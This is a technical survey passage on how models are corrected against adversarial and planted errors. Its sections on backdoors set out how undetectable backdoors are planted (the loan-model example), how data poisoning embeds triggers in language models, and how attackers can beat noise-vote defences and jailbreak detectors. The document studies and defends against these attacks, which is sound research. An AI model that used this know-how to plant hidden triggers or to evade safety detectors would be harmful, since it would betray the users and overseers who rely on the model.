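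The corrector is built on the fact that rotations don't change the label, and that fact nearly solves this task by itself. Randomly rotating x is the same as drawing a random point of the same length, so the corrector discards everything about x except its length. No equivalent transformation is known for photographs. Turning a photograph of a cat upside down or shifting it slightly usually preserves its label, but doesn't produce a photograph of a random cat.

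In *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018) solve the same task without a base model or rotations. They sample points from both spheres and link any two that are less than about 1.49 apart. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. So the inner points all link to each other, while the outer points stay isolated. They classify a new point as inner if it links to the inner points.

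Garg and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier withstands changes of up to 0.0375, except on a share of the points that shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. Their method also indirectly measures length. A new point of length r is about √(1 + r²) from a random inner point, so it links to the group when r is below about 1.10.

### Errors left after correction

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any model with a given error rate on the inner sphere has errors close to most points on that sphere. The rotation corrector seems to avoid this limit, since it can start from a model with a 1% error rate and end with no errors near the inner sphere.

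There is no contradiction, because the theorem applies to the errors of the corrected model, which has none on the sphere. A vote over all possible rotations gives the same answer at every point of a sphere, so its error set is either the whole sphere or empty. It is empty whenever the base model errs on less than half of the sphere.

A vote over 11 rotations can still fail. But if the corrector draws new rotations each time, the vote has the same chance of failing on every input, so an attacker gains nothing by searching the sphere for a bad point.

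If the corrector instead draws 11 rotations once and reuses them, the corrected model gives a fixed answer at each point. On average over the choice of rotations, it errs on about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the inner sphere. If this is its error rate, the theorem implies that the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.27, compared with a limit of 0.10 for the original model with its 1% error rate. An attacker who knows the rotations can look for a point where at least six of the 11 rotated copies are errors.

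The same reasoning applies to any corrector that gives a fixed answer for each input, because the isoperimetric inequality holds for all sets, including the error set of a corrected model. For Gaussian noise, let μ′ be the share of noisy copies of x that the corrected model gets wrong when given them as inputs. If 0 < μ′ < 1/2, the median distance from a noisy copy to the corrected model's nearest error is again at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ′).

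With σ = 0.1, a median distance of 1 requires μ′ below 10⁻²³. So a corrector can move errors far from typical noisy copies only by making them extremely rare or removing them.

The base model has a noise error rate of 1% with all four error sets, but μ′ varies widely. It is still 1% for the half-space, and zero for the thin layer and the scattered cells. For the distant shell, μ′ is nearly 100%, because the vote is wrong at points more than 1.36 from x and the noisy copies are about 5.54 away.

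On the sphere, the average distance to the nearest error can stay at a fixed t as the dimension n grows only if the error rate is roughly e^(−nt²/2) or less. The errors of Garg and colleagues' classifier can stay at a constant distance because its error rate also falls exponentially with n. A corrector that reuses its rotations would need a number of queries proportional to n.

### Voting within fixed cells

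The rotation corrector requires a symmetry that most tasks lack. Głuch and Urbanke wanted a method that makes any accurate classifier robust, with a guarantee based on the classifier's error rate on ordinary data. The noise vote's guarantee depends instead on the classifier's error rate under random noise at each input.

Their first idea was to keep the noise vote but give more weight to points where data are common. This fixes the two-disc example, because points outside both discs no longer count. But they describe a case where this version fails badly. One class has a small, dense clump of data surrounded by a huge number of faint clumps, and the base model is wrong only on the dense one. At each faint clump, the dense clump outweighs all the others in the vote, so the vote is wrong there too. The error rate rises from exponentially small in n to at least a quarter.

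To limit this influence, Głuch and Urbanke divide the space into cells. For an input x, the corrector finds the cell that contains x, runs the base model on data examples from that cell, and returns the majority label. This does not require the examples' true labels.

Suppose the two classes are more than a distance D apart, and no cell is wider than D. Each cell then contains data from only one class. The majority label in a cell can be wrong only if the base model errs on at least half of the data there. The wrong cells therefore contain at most twice as much data as the base model gets wrong, so the corrected model's error rate is at most 2μ, however the errors are arranged. If the classes are closer together in places, the bound increases by twice the share of data that would have to be removed to separate them by more than D.

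The corrected model is also constant within each cell, so an attacker must move x across a wall to change the answer. Głuch and Urbanke place the cells at random so that no input is especially likely to be near a wall, but in high dimensions most points are still very close to one. On the concentric spheres, the cells can be at most 0.3 in diameter. If they are cubes in 500 dimensions, each side is 0.013 long, and 10% of the points are within about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of a wall. In n dimensions, a partition built from overlapping balls improves the guaranteed distance from the order of 1/n^1.5 to the order of 1/n.

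They argue that no classifier with a similar error rate could do much better on the spheres, but their calculation seems to be wrong. It assumes that widening a cap by ε multiplies its share of the sphere by about (1 + ε)ⁿ, which is true only for very small caps. By that formula, a 1% cap widened by 0.008 in 500 dimensions would cover about half of the sphere, but it would actually cover about 1.6%. The spheres theorem allows distances of order 1/√n at a fixed error rate, so the guarantee falls short of the limit by a factor that grows like √n.

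The guaranteed distance rises to the order of 1/√n if the corrector draws new cells for every query and the attacker has to choose the altered input before they are drawn. The attacker then can't aim at a particular wall, and a short move in any one direction is unlikely to cross one. With fixed cells, the attacker can search every direction for the nearest wall. Fresh randomness helps the rotation corrector for the same reason.

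The need for examples is a more serious obstacle. The inner sphere alone would need more than 10²⁶⁰ cells of width 0.3, so almost every new input would fall into a cell with no examples. Głuch and Urbanke suggest querying the base model at random points in the cell instead, and they take the success of noise votes on photographs as evidence that this could work. Their guarantee doesn't cover this version, because a classifier with a low error rate on the data may still be wrong at most of the other points in a cell.

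## Correcting models whose errors were planted

Most of the errors so far arose by accident, but whoever trains a model can also put errors into it on purpose. These planted errors are called a backdoor, and they are the hardest case for a corrector because the attacker can place them wherever the corrector is weakest.

### Errors near every input that no test finds

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on applications that the company has never seen. But the company has kept a secret key that it can use to alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The company can then sell this service to applicants.

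They prove that such a model can be computationally indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, meaning that no algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the size of the model can tell the two apart noticeably better than by guessing. If testers can only query the model, any classifier can be tampered with in this way. Every input then has a planted error close to it, yet without the key no efficient tester can find even one input on which the tampered model and the original disagree. For certain simple networks, even efficient testers who have the weights and the training data can't detect the planted errors. These results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, so an efficient and reliable test could be used to solve problems that cryptographers believe are intractable.

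Errors can be near every input and never turn up in tests, because in high dimensions every input has an enormous number of neighbors. If each of the 3,072 colour values of a small photograph may go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ altered versions. Suppose only one in 10¹⁰⁰ of them is an error. The photograph then has more than 10¹³⁶⁰ errors within one step per value, but the probability that a billion random tests would find one is about 10⁻⁹¹. The planted errors in these models also make up a vanishingly small share of the inputs.

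More sophisticated tests don't help either. A gradient search is also an efficient algorithm, so if honest training would have produced a model with no errors near its inputs, the search can't find the planted ones, because finding them would distinguish the two models. For the same reason, no efficient procedure can reliably certify that a model of this kind has no nearby errors. The certificates of Cohen and colleagues don't contradict this, because they cover the noise vote, not the base model.

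### Averaging over noise at evaluation time

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues offer a partial remedy that resembles the noise vote. It applies to models whose outputs are numbers between −1 and 1. The corrector answers for x by averaging the model's outputs over copies of x with Gaussian noise added.

They prove that the averages at two inputs a distance D apart differ by at most 3.84D/σ for any base model, because the noisy copies of nearby inputs overlap heavily. Using the total variation distance between the two sets of copies lowers the constant to about 0.8. A small change to x, planted or not, therefore cannot change the average much.

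Staying accurate requires assumptions about the true function. If its slope is never more than L and the inputs are uniform over some region, averaging raises the mean error by at most 2Lσ√n. This is twice the most that the true value can change over a typical noise length. Suppose that the true value needs a distance of at least g to go from −1 to 1, so that L = 2/g. To keep the added error below 0.1, the noise can be at most g/40 long, which for n = 3,072 means that σ is at most about g/2,200. The guarantee then only covers changes even shorter than that. (The example in the paper sets L = n^(−3/4). On inputs with entries of 1 and −1, such a function could vary by at most 0.27 when n = 3,072, so it would be almost constant.)

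The defender can detect a bad choice of σ by measuring the averaged model's accuracy on labelled examples. The number of queries doesn't depend on n, but estimating the average to within 0.01 with 99.9% confidence takes about 152,000 queries by the paper's formula.

A more serious problem is that an attacker who knows σ can plant errors that need larger changes and persist under the noise. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues state that the method guarantees nothing in this case, and hope that other means would detect such large changes.

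Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, point out that noise votes in general, unlike the linear corrector, fail when an attacker makes the base model wrong all around one chosen x, which the attacker can do without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy. The averaged model still varies smoothly near x, as the theorem guarantees, but its output there is wrong.

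### A stated assumption or scepticism

In *Handling adversarial errors*, a post on the explanatory website Arbital, Paul Christiano asks how much it should count against a method that it fails when someone chooses the errors. Theory can often give a limit on how many mistakes a learning system makes in total, but it gives little information about when they occur. A scheme that relies on such a system should therefore still work if the system's few mistakes fall in the worst possible places. If it doesn't, Christiano argues, we should either find an assumption that rules out the particular failure or be sceptical of the scheme.

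His example is a system that answers whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is odd or even. To check it, we ask the same question about 1 to 4,000 and 4,001 to 8,000 and see whether the three answers are consistent. We then pick one half at random and repeat the process until we reach a single number, which we check by hand. Suppose the system's only mistake is counting 1 as prime. Its answers are all consistent with each other, but its answer for 1 to 8,000 is wrong, and a round of checking exposes the mistake only if it ends at the number 1, which has a probability of 1 in 8,000.

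The scheme is fragile because the final answer depends on all 8,000 numbers and each round checks only one. Each trial of the corrector for linear functions depends on only two random answers, so an error rate of one in 8,000 would hardly matter, wherever the errors were.

By Christiano's standard, a noise vote works only if errors are a minority among the noisy copies of every input that matters. Ford and colleagues' measurements make this plausible for many photographs when the errors are accidental, but there is no reason to believe it when the person who trained the model chose the errors.

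### Removing errors without finding them

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues make their assumption about the task instead of the model. They compare their approach to washing hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

Many different models have a low error rate on ordinary inputs, and an attacker plants errors by maliciously choosing one of them. To count as secure, a corrector must give essentially the same output whichever of these accurate models it receives, so that the attacker's choice makes no difference. *Global mitigation* returns an entire cleaned model, whereas *local mitigation* takes one input x and returns only the cleaned model's answer for x. Both must take fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the suspect model and train a replacement.

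The base model has to be accurate on average, which the defender can check on random labelled examples. The defender usually also has to assume that the true labels, which the attacker cannot choose, are close to a function of some suitable kind. The attacker may choose the model, and the defender assumes nothing about where its errors are.

Their global corrector works on lists of n values, each 1 or −1, with all lists equally likely. Choose any set of positions and multiply the values there. The product, called a parity, is again 1 or −1. Every function on these lists is a weighted sum of parities, and the weights are its Fourier coefficients. The assumption is that the true labels are close to a "heavy" function, one whose coefficients are all either zero or at least τ in size. The corrector then takes three steps:

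1. Query the base model using the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds the parities with large coefficients. With high probability, its list includes every parity with a coefficient of at least 2τ/3 and none with a coefficient below τ/2.
2. Estimate the coefficient of each listed parity from fresh labelled examples, without using the base model.
3. Return the weighted sum of these parities as the cleaned model.

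Only the list passes from the suspect model to the cleaned one, and the attacker can't influence it. If the base model and the heavy function each have a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)² on the true labels, their corresponding coefficients differ by at most τ/3. Coefficients that are at least τ in the heavy function are then at least 2τ/3 in the base model, and those that are zero are at most τ/3, so every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list.

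Small decision trees satisfy the assumption. For example, a tree that asks at most seven yes-or-no questions about 128 inputs has τ = 1/64. When the depth grows like log n, where n is the number of inputs, the corrector runs in polynomial time, whereas researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn such functions from random examples alone. But the theorem requires an extremely accurate base model. For yes-or-no labels, the error rate can be at most (τ/12)², or about one in 590,000 for this tree.

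### A corrector for nearly linear functions

The local corrector for linear functions is the clearest example of how random self-reduction applies to learned models. The inputs are drawn uniformly from a convex region inside a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and the output is a number. The true labels are within δ/(20n) of some linear function (plus a constant) on at least 99% of inputs. The base model is within δ/(20n) of the true labels on at least 99% of inputs and may return anything on the rest.

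The subtraction trick for linear functions modulo N doesn't work here, because one of its two queries would depend on x, as it did over the real numbers. The new corrector instead finds two random points on a line through x:

1. Draw a point u uniformly from the region.
2. Draw the line from x through u to the edge of the region, and let t be its length. Choose a second point v on this line, at distance t·w^(1/n) from x, where w is uniform between 0 and 1.
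3. Query the base model at u and v, and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x.
4. Discard the result if u and v are too close together, specifically if the gap between them is less than 1/(4n) of the distance from x to u.
5. Repeat with fresh points and return the median of the results.

For example, if the model returns 5.3 at distance 0.9 from x and 5.2 at distance 0.8, the line through these values reaches 4.4 at x.

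The rule for choosing v makes v, like u, uniformly random over the region. In n dimensions, the volume within distance r of x grows like rⁿ, so most points in any direction are near the edge. A v chosen evenly along the line would be close to x too often, and an attacker could exploit this by planting errors around x. With the correct rule, each query is a uniformly random point whatever x is, and the model is accurate at most points in the region.

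A pair is bad if the model or the true label is too far off at either point, which happens with probability at most 4%. At least one pair in eight survives step 4, so at most 32% of the surviving pairs are bad. Each good pair gives an answer within 0.9δ of the linear function's value at x, and so does the median as long as fewer than half of the surviving pairs are bad.

With 320s pairs, which take at most 640s queries, the final answer is off by more than 0.9δ with probability at most 4e^(−s). For s = 10, that is at most 6,400 queries and a failure probability below one in 5,000. The bound holds for every x, including one the attacker has chosen, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n.

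The accuracy that the base model needs does grow with n. For n = 3,072, both points are typically more than 99.9% of the way to the edge and very close together, so extending the line back to x magnifies small inaccuracies thousands of times. For the answer to be within 0.1, the model has to be accurate to within about 0.0000016 on 99% of inputs.

The saving is also modest for linear functions, because about 3,073 exact labels are enough to learn one in 3,072 dimensions from scratch. The corrector is useful mainly when true labels are hard to obtain and the model is easy to query.

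An attacker can still decide where the answer falls within the permitted error of δ. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues give a second version that uses labelled examples to measure the model's bias and subtract it. This removes any systematic push in one direction, provided the noise in the true labels is random and symmetric. The second version also magnifies errors less in very high dimensions. However, its guarantee has large constants, and by the paper's formulas, getting within δ with 99% confidence takes about 48 million labelled examples.

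For polynomials of degree d, the corrector queries d + 1 points on each line, as Lipton's rule does. With s lines, it makes s(d + 1) queries, and its failure probability falls exponentially with s. The model may be badly wrong on up to 1/(20d) of inputs, but elsewhere it must be 4(80nd²)^d times as accurate as the final answer. For quadratic functions with n = 3,072, this factor is about four trillion. The factor is still exponentially better than the one in Arora and colleagues' method for the real numbers, though that method doesn't need to know the input distribution.

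Some of this loss is unavoidable. The quadratic function 1 − ‖x‖² equals 1 at the centre of the ball, but with n = 3,072 it is below 0.02 on all but a trillionth of the ball, because almost all of the volume is near the surface. A model that always returns 0 is therefore accurate almost everywhere, whether the true function is this quadratic or zero. Querying that model cannot reveal whether the right answer at the centre is 1 or 0. This argument shows that a loss of order √n is necessary for quadratics. That loss is far less than four trillion, so better correctors may exist.

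### Tasks that meet the assumption

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues leave open whether this kind of correction works for broader families of functions that are common in real data. They also show that correction requires some structure in the true labels. If the labels were independent coin flips, answers at other inputs would carry no information about the label of x, and a corrector could do no better than learning from examples.

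The bank's loan model probably doesn't meet these conditions. Applicants are not spread uniformly over a convex region, and a decision to approve or refuse jumps at a threshold, so it isn't close to a linear function. Photographs fit the conditions even less well. A model that replaces a slow engineering calculation might be a more promising case, because the engineers can choose the input distribution and may know that the output is nearly linear over the range they care about.

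The assumption is easiest to justify when people designed the target. *GPM* (2025) considers software that protects personal data by adding Gaussian noise to published statistics, where an attacker may have tampered with the noise. One remedy is to keep only the length of the noise vector and give it a uniformly random direction. Gaussian noise that nobody has tampered with is equally likely to point in any direction, so the rotation does it no harm. But the rotation discards almost everything that came from the suspect source, so the remedy is close to drawing new noise. The rotation corrector on the concentric spheres also kept only the length of its input.

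### Errors planted through training data

Many attackers don't control the whole training process and can only add bad examples to the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that errors planted only through the labels of such examples can't have the cryptographic protection of the 2022 results. The attacker's hidden rule decides which inputs trigger the bad behavior, and the model has to learn this rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training, so the defender can learn any rule that the model can.

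Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as triggers. When one secret position determined whether a sequence was a trigger, the attacked models learned the rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both sets of models did no better than guessing on new sequences, although the attacked models had memorized many of their training examples.

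The defender needs representative examples of triggers, which may be hard to get. When they aren't available, Kaneko calls correction without detection the natural response. But correctors have been proven to work only for the narrow families of functions above, so practical defences for language models have no such proof.

One of these is *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), which protects models that write code for computer chips. It reduces each request to the essential function of the hardware, which removes suspicious words before they can trigger anything. The attacks succeeded about 89% of the time on average without a defence, but with this one they succeeded 2.16% of the time on one benchmark and 1.39% on another. This approach also relies on a property of the task, because it assumes that the right code depends only on what the chip has to do. A trigger hidden in the requested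 function itself might survive.

A corrector can also expose planted errors one at a time. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) points out that in classification, the model is wrong whenever its answer differs from a reliable one. This doesn't contradict the 2022 results, where the defender has to find a bad input without the key, because here the attacker supplies one. The method fails when the model generates text, because two different answers may both be right.

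## Text: votes over randomly altered wording

A text is a sequence of symbols, so adding Gaussian noise to it makes no sense. The usual distance between two texts of the same length is the number of positions where they differ. Errors can be close to most inputs under this distance too, and voting over randomly altered copies of a text can correct some of them, but changing a single word can change the correct answer.

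### Errors within √n changes

Mahloujifar and colleagues prove a general bound for inputs whose n symbols are drawn independently, even if each position has its own distribution. If a model has error rate μ, the average number of changes that turn an input into an error is at most

√(n ln(1/μ)/2).

To prove the bound, let h(x) be the smallest number of changes that turn x into an error, and let a be the average of h. Changing one symbol changes h by at most 1, so by McDiarmid's inequality, h is at least b below its average with probability at most e^(−2b²/n). On every error, h is 0, which is below its average by a, so μ ≤ e^(−2a²/n). Solving for a gives the bound.

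For inputs of 1,000 symbols and a 1% error rate, the average distance to the nearest error is at most 48 changes. Another inequality from the same paper shows that at least half of the inputs are within 73 changes of an error.

For random bits, the exact worst case is known. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) uses a theorem from the 1960s showing that Hamming balls are the sets that grow least. A Hamming ball contains all strings within a given number of flips of one central string. A ball centred on the string of all 1s contains every string with at least a certain number of 1s.

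A string of 1,000 random bits has 500 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000/2 ≈ 15.8. The ball contains 1% of all strings if it starts about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, at 537 ones. The median string has 500 ones, so 37 flips turn it into an error, and about 74 flips are enough for 99% of strings. These distances are short, since two random strings differ in about 500 positions. No other error set with the same error rate has a larger median distance.

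Natural text doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption, because its words depend on one another. Suppose 1% of the texts a classifier receives are in Finnish, and it gets exactly those wrong. Its error rate is 1%, but almost all of the words in an English text would have to change to Finnish before the classifier got it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues acknowledge that results of this kind don't cover the distributions that produce images, voices or other data of practical interest.

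Real texts can still be a small wording change away from texts that a model gets wrong. *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sentence that calls an airline's response to delayed flights "thoughtful". A language model is likely to classify the sentence as positive, but replacing "thoughtful" with "polite" can change the classification.

### Hiding most of the words

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, designed a vote to defend against attackers who change a few pixels by any amount. The same method works for text. The corrector keeps k of the n words at random, replaces the rest with a placeholder and runs the base model to get a label. It repeats this many times, choosing the words again each time, and returns the most common label.

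The certificate comes from counting. Suppose an attacker changes d words, and imagine running the vote on the original and the altered text with the same random choices. Whenever the k visible words include none of the changed ones, the two masked texts are identical and get the same label. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k words out of n, and C(n − d, k) of them avoid every changed word. The share of copies that get any particular label can therefore differ between the two texts by at most

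Δ = 1 − C(n − d, k)/C(n, k).

If an attacker changes 5 of a text's 100 words and 10 randomly chosen words are left visible, the visible words include no changed word with probability 0.58, so Δ is 0.42. A vote between two labels is safe if the leading label's probability is above 0.50 + 0.42, or about 0.92. The proof holds for any base model and any replacement words. In practice, the corrector estimates the leading label's probability from a sample, as it does for the Gaussian certificate.

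Even if every copy gets the same label, the certificate can't cover more changes than the last column shows for a text of 100 words:

| Visible words | Share needed to certify one changed word | Most changed words it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | impossible | 0 |
| 30 | 80% | 1 |
| 20 | 70% | 3 |
| 10 | 60% | 6 |
| 5 | 55% | 12 |

The limit depends mainly on the fraction of words that stay visible. With 10 words visible out of 1,000, the limit rises to 66 changes, but few questions about a long text can be answered from 1% of its words.

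Levine and Feizi's vote was about 97% accurate on MNIST digits with 45 of 784 pixels visible. It certified more than half of the images against any change of up to 8 pixels.

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) applied the method to text in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*. They certified more than half of the texts in AG News, a set of news items sorted by topic, against changes to any five words, and more than half of those in SST-2, a set of short sentences from film reviews, against changes to any two. Earlier certificates covered only synonym swaps, and Zeng and colleagues object that those methods assumed the defender knew how the attacker would choose the synonyms.

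Search engines can use a similar vote. In *RobustMask*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) hide random words in documents and vote on which of two documents fits a query better. They aim to guarantee that changing a limited number of words in a document outside the top results can't move it into them. They report certifying over 20% of the candidates in the top ten against changes to up to 30% of their content, while the usual measures of ranking quality fell by 1% to 2%.

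A counting argument alone could give a 30% guarantee only if each copy showed a single word, because two visible words are both unchanged less than half the time. If the copies show the ranker more than one word each, a guarantee this large needs a further assumption about how the ranker treats changed words.

### Filling the gaps

Masked text is hard to read, just as noisy photographs are hard to recognize, so researchers have tried to restore it before classifying. The method of Wang and colleagues has four steps:

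1. A language model shortens the text to its most important words.
2. The corrector hides random words and fills the gaps with similar ones, mostly from a dictionary of synonyms.
3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and keeps only the largest group.
4. The base model labels the texts in this group, and the most common label wins.

They tested it with ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and 1,000 altered copies of each text. The table gives the average certified radius in words, with all three methods working on shortened texts:

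| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K (school maths problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding only | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Gaps filled by a language model | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| Wang and colleagues | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Their method was also about 6.8 times as fast as having a language model fill the gaps.

However, the counting proof doesn't seem to support these radii. The proof requires the two altered texts to be identical whenever the changed words are hidden. If the corrector fills a gap with a synonym of the hidden word, an attacker who replaces "thoughtful" with "polite" causes the gap to be filled with a synonym of "polite", so the texts differ. An attacker's change could also affect which group is the largest, or which words survive the shortening. The radii are therefore better read as a measure of the vote's stability than as a guarantee.

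Tests with known attacks suggest a modest improvement. On SST-2, with the open model Vicuna as the base model, the TextBugger attack succeeded 52% of the time against hiding alone and 41% against the full method.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to a random subset of an input's parts instead of hiding them, which avoids leaving gaps. This gave a better balance of accuracy and certified robustness on images and graphs, where an attacker may make only slight changes to a few parts.

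### When one word changes the right answer

Voting over noisy copies relies on the noise preserving the label, but removing the word "not" from a review may reverse its meaning. If only a tenth of the words stay visible, a 20-word review keeps two, and often neither indicates the reviewer's opinion. The base model then has too little information to classify the review reliably, and the vote can be wrong however many copies the corrector draws.

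A certificate can also cover changes that should alter the answer. Suppose a vote answers 7 to the problem "Ann has three apples and buys four more. How many does she have?" and has a valid certificate against any one changed word. The vote must still answer 7 when "four" becomes "five", but the correct answer is then 8, so the certificate proves that there is an error one word away from the original problem.

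Diochnos and colleagues use the term "truth proximity" for the assumption that small changes never affect the correct answer. This assumption is reasonable for images that look the same to people, but not for arithmetic problems.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) judged how many tokens (words or pieces of words) someone would have to remove from each of 50 harmful requests to make it harmless. The label "harmful" stays correct only up to one token fewer than that, an average of 2.12 tokens. A detector with a larger certified radius would have to flag some harmless requests.

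### Certifying a detector of harmful requests

Chen and colleagues certified detectors that are language models instructed to flag harmful requests. The noise either hides each token with probability β or replaces it with a random token with that probability. If an attacker changes d tokens, hiding covers all of them with probability β^d. In the worst case, the detector fails on all the remaining copies, so the share of flagged copies can fall by at most 1 − β^d.

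They used β = 0.1, so a single changed token stays visible 90% of the time and no certificate for a majority vote is possible. They therefore use a far lower threshold, flagging a request if more than about 46 in a million noisy copies look harmful. By the formula, hiding tokens can then certify robustness to at most four changed tokens.

With GPT-4o as the base model and a million copies per request, the average certified radius was 2.00 tokens when tokens were hidden and 2.02 when they were randomly replaced. Both are close to 2.12 tokens, the radius over which the label itself holds. With Llama-3-8B, the radii were 1.82 and 1.54 tokens, respectively.

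In theory, random replacement is at least as good as hiding if the detector flags the same share of copies, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens the advantage nearly vanishes. Hiding works better in practice because hidden positions are marked, so the model can ignore them.

These radii depend on the low threshold. When Chen and colleagues raised it to 10% or 50%, the average radius fell to zero in the cases they examined. They chose the threshold using ordinary requests, but say that this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. The low threshold also means that the detector needs a lot of computation near the threshold, where it flags about one copy in 22,000.

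Repeating each request five times raised the estimated reach of the correct label to 14.6 tokens, because an attacker would have to alter every repetition. But with β = 0.25, the certified radius for hiding rose only to 6.84. At this threshold, the formula caps the radius at seven, however long the request is. A higher β raises the cap, but the noise then hides more of the words that make the request harmful.

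SmoothLLM, a defence by Robey and co-authors, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and takes a vote on the responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once more than k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) assumes more realistically that the attack can survive on a small share ε of such copies. The guarantee still doesn't cover a new attack that survives random changes more often. As with the other correctors, it also requires that the attacker can't see the random changes in advance.

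### Pictures and text together

Models that take pictures and text usually reply in sentences, and two correct replies rarely match word for word. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* therefore uses an automatic check to sort the replies into classes that can be counted as votes.

Delattre and colleagues avoid this problem because their safety filter outputs only "safe" or "unsafe". They built 400 test cases from internet memes whose picture and text are harmless separately but harmful together. The attacker may alter the picture and add tokens to the text.

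Separate certificates for changes to two parts of the input can't be combined, because both changes reduce the same margin. Suppose 85% of noisy copies are classified as unsafe, the threshold is one half, and a permitted change to either part can lower that share by up to 30 percentage points. Either change alone leaves at least 55%, but both together could leave only 25%.

The joint certificate uses the same worst-case argument as the Gaussian one, which ranks noisy copies by the ratio of their likelihood with the attack to their likelihood without it. The noise on the picture is independent of the noise on the text, so this ratio is the picture's ratio multiplied by the text's.

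They used the same very low threshold as Chen and colleagues. On the 100 cases where at least one method gave a useful certificate, the averages were:

| Certificate | Picture radius | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 3.99 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 3.26 |
| Joint | 3.76 | 3.07 |

The two joint figures are separate averages, and the picture radius allows for one added token, not three. When the attacker could add three tokens and change the picture by 0.5, the filter kept a certified correct answer in 38% of cases. With five or more added tokens, almost nothing could be certified.

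Replacing more of the added tokens with random ones makes the certificate cover longer additions, but on fewer inputs. At a replacement rate of 10%, the certificate covered 82% of inputs and an average of 2.3 added tokens. At 50%, it covered 59% of inputs and an average of 4.0 added tokens.

The full calculation took about 500 seconds per input on a high-end graphics card, compared with 156 seconds for the picture alone. Running the model on 10,000 noisy copies took nearly all of that time.

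The joint certificate was much weaker when the attacker could change tokens anywhere in the text. Its average fell to 0.33 tokens, compared with 1.02 for text alone. Delattre and colleagues attribute these small numbers to the unsafe prompts themselves, because changing one or two tokens can often switch the model's decision between safe and unsafe.
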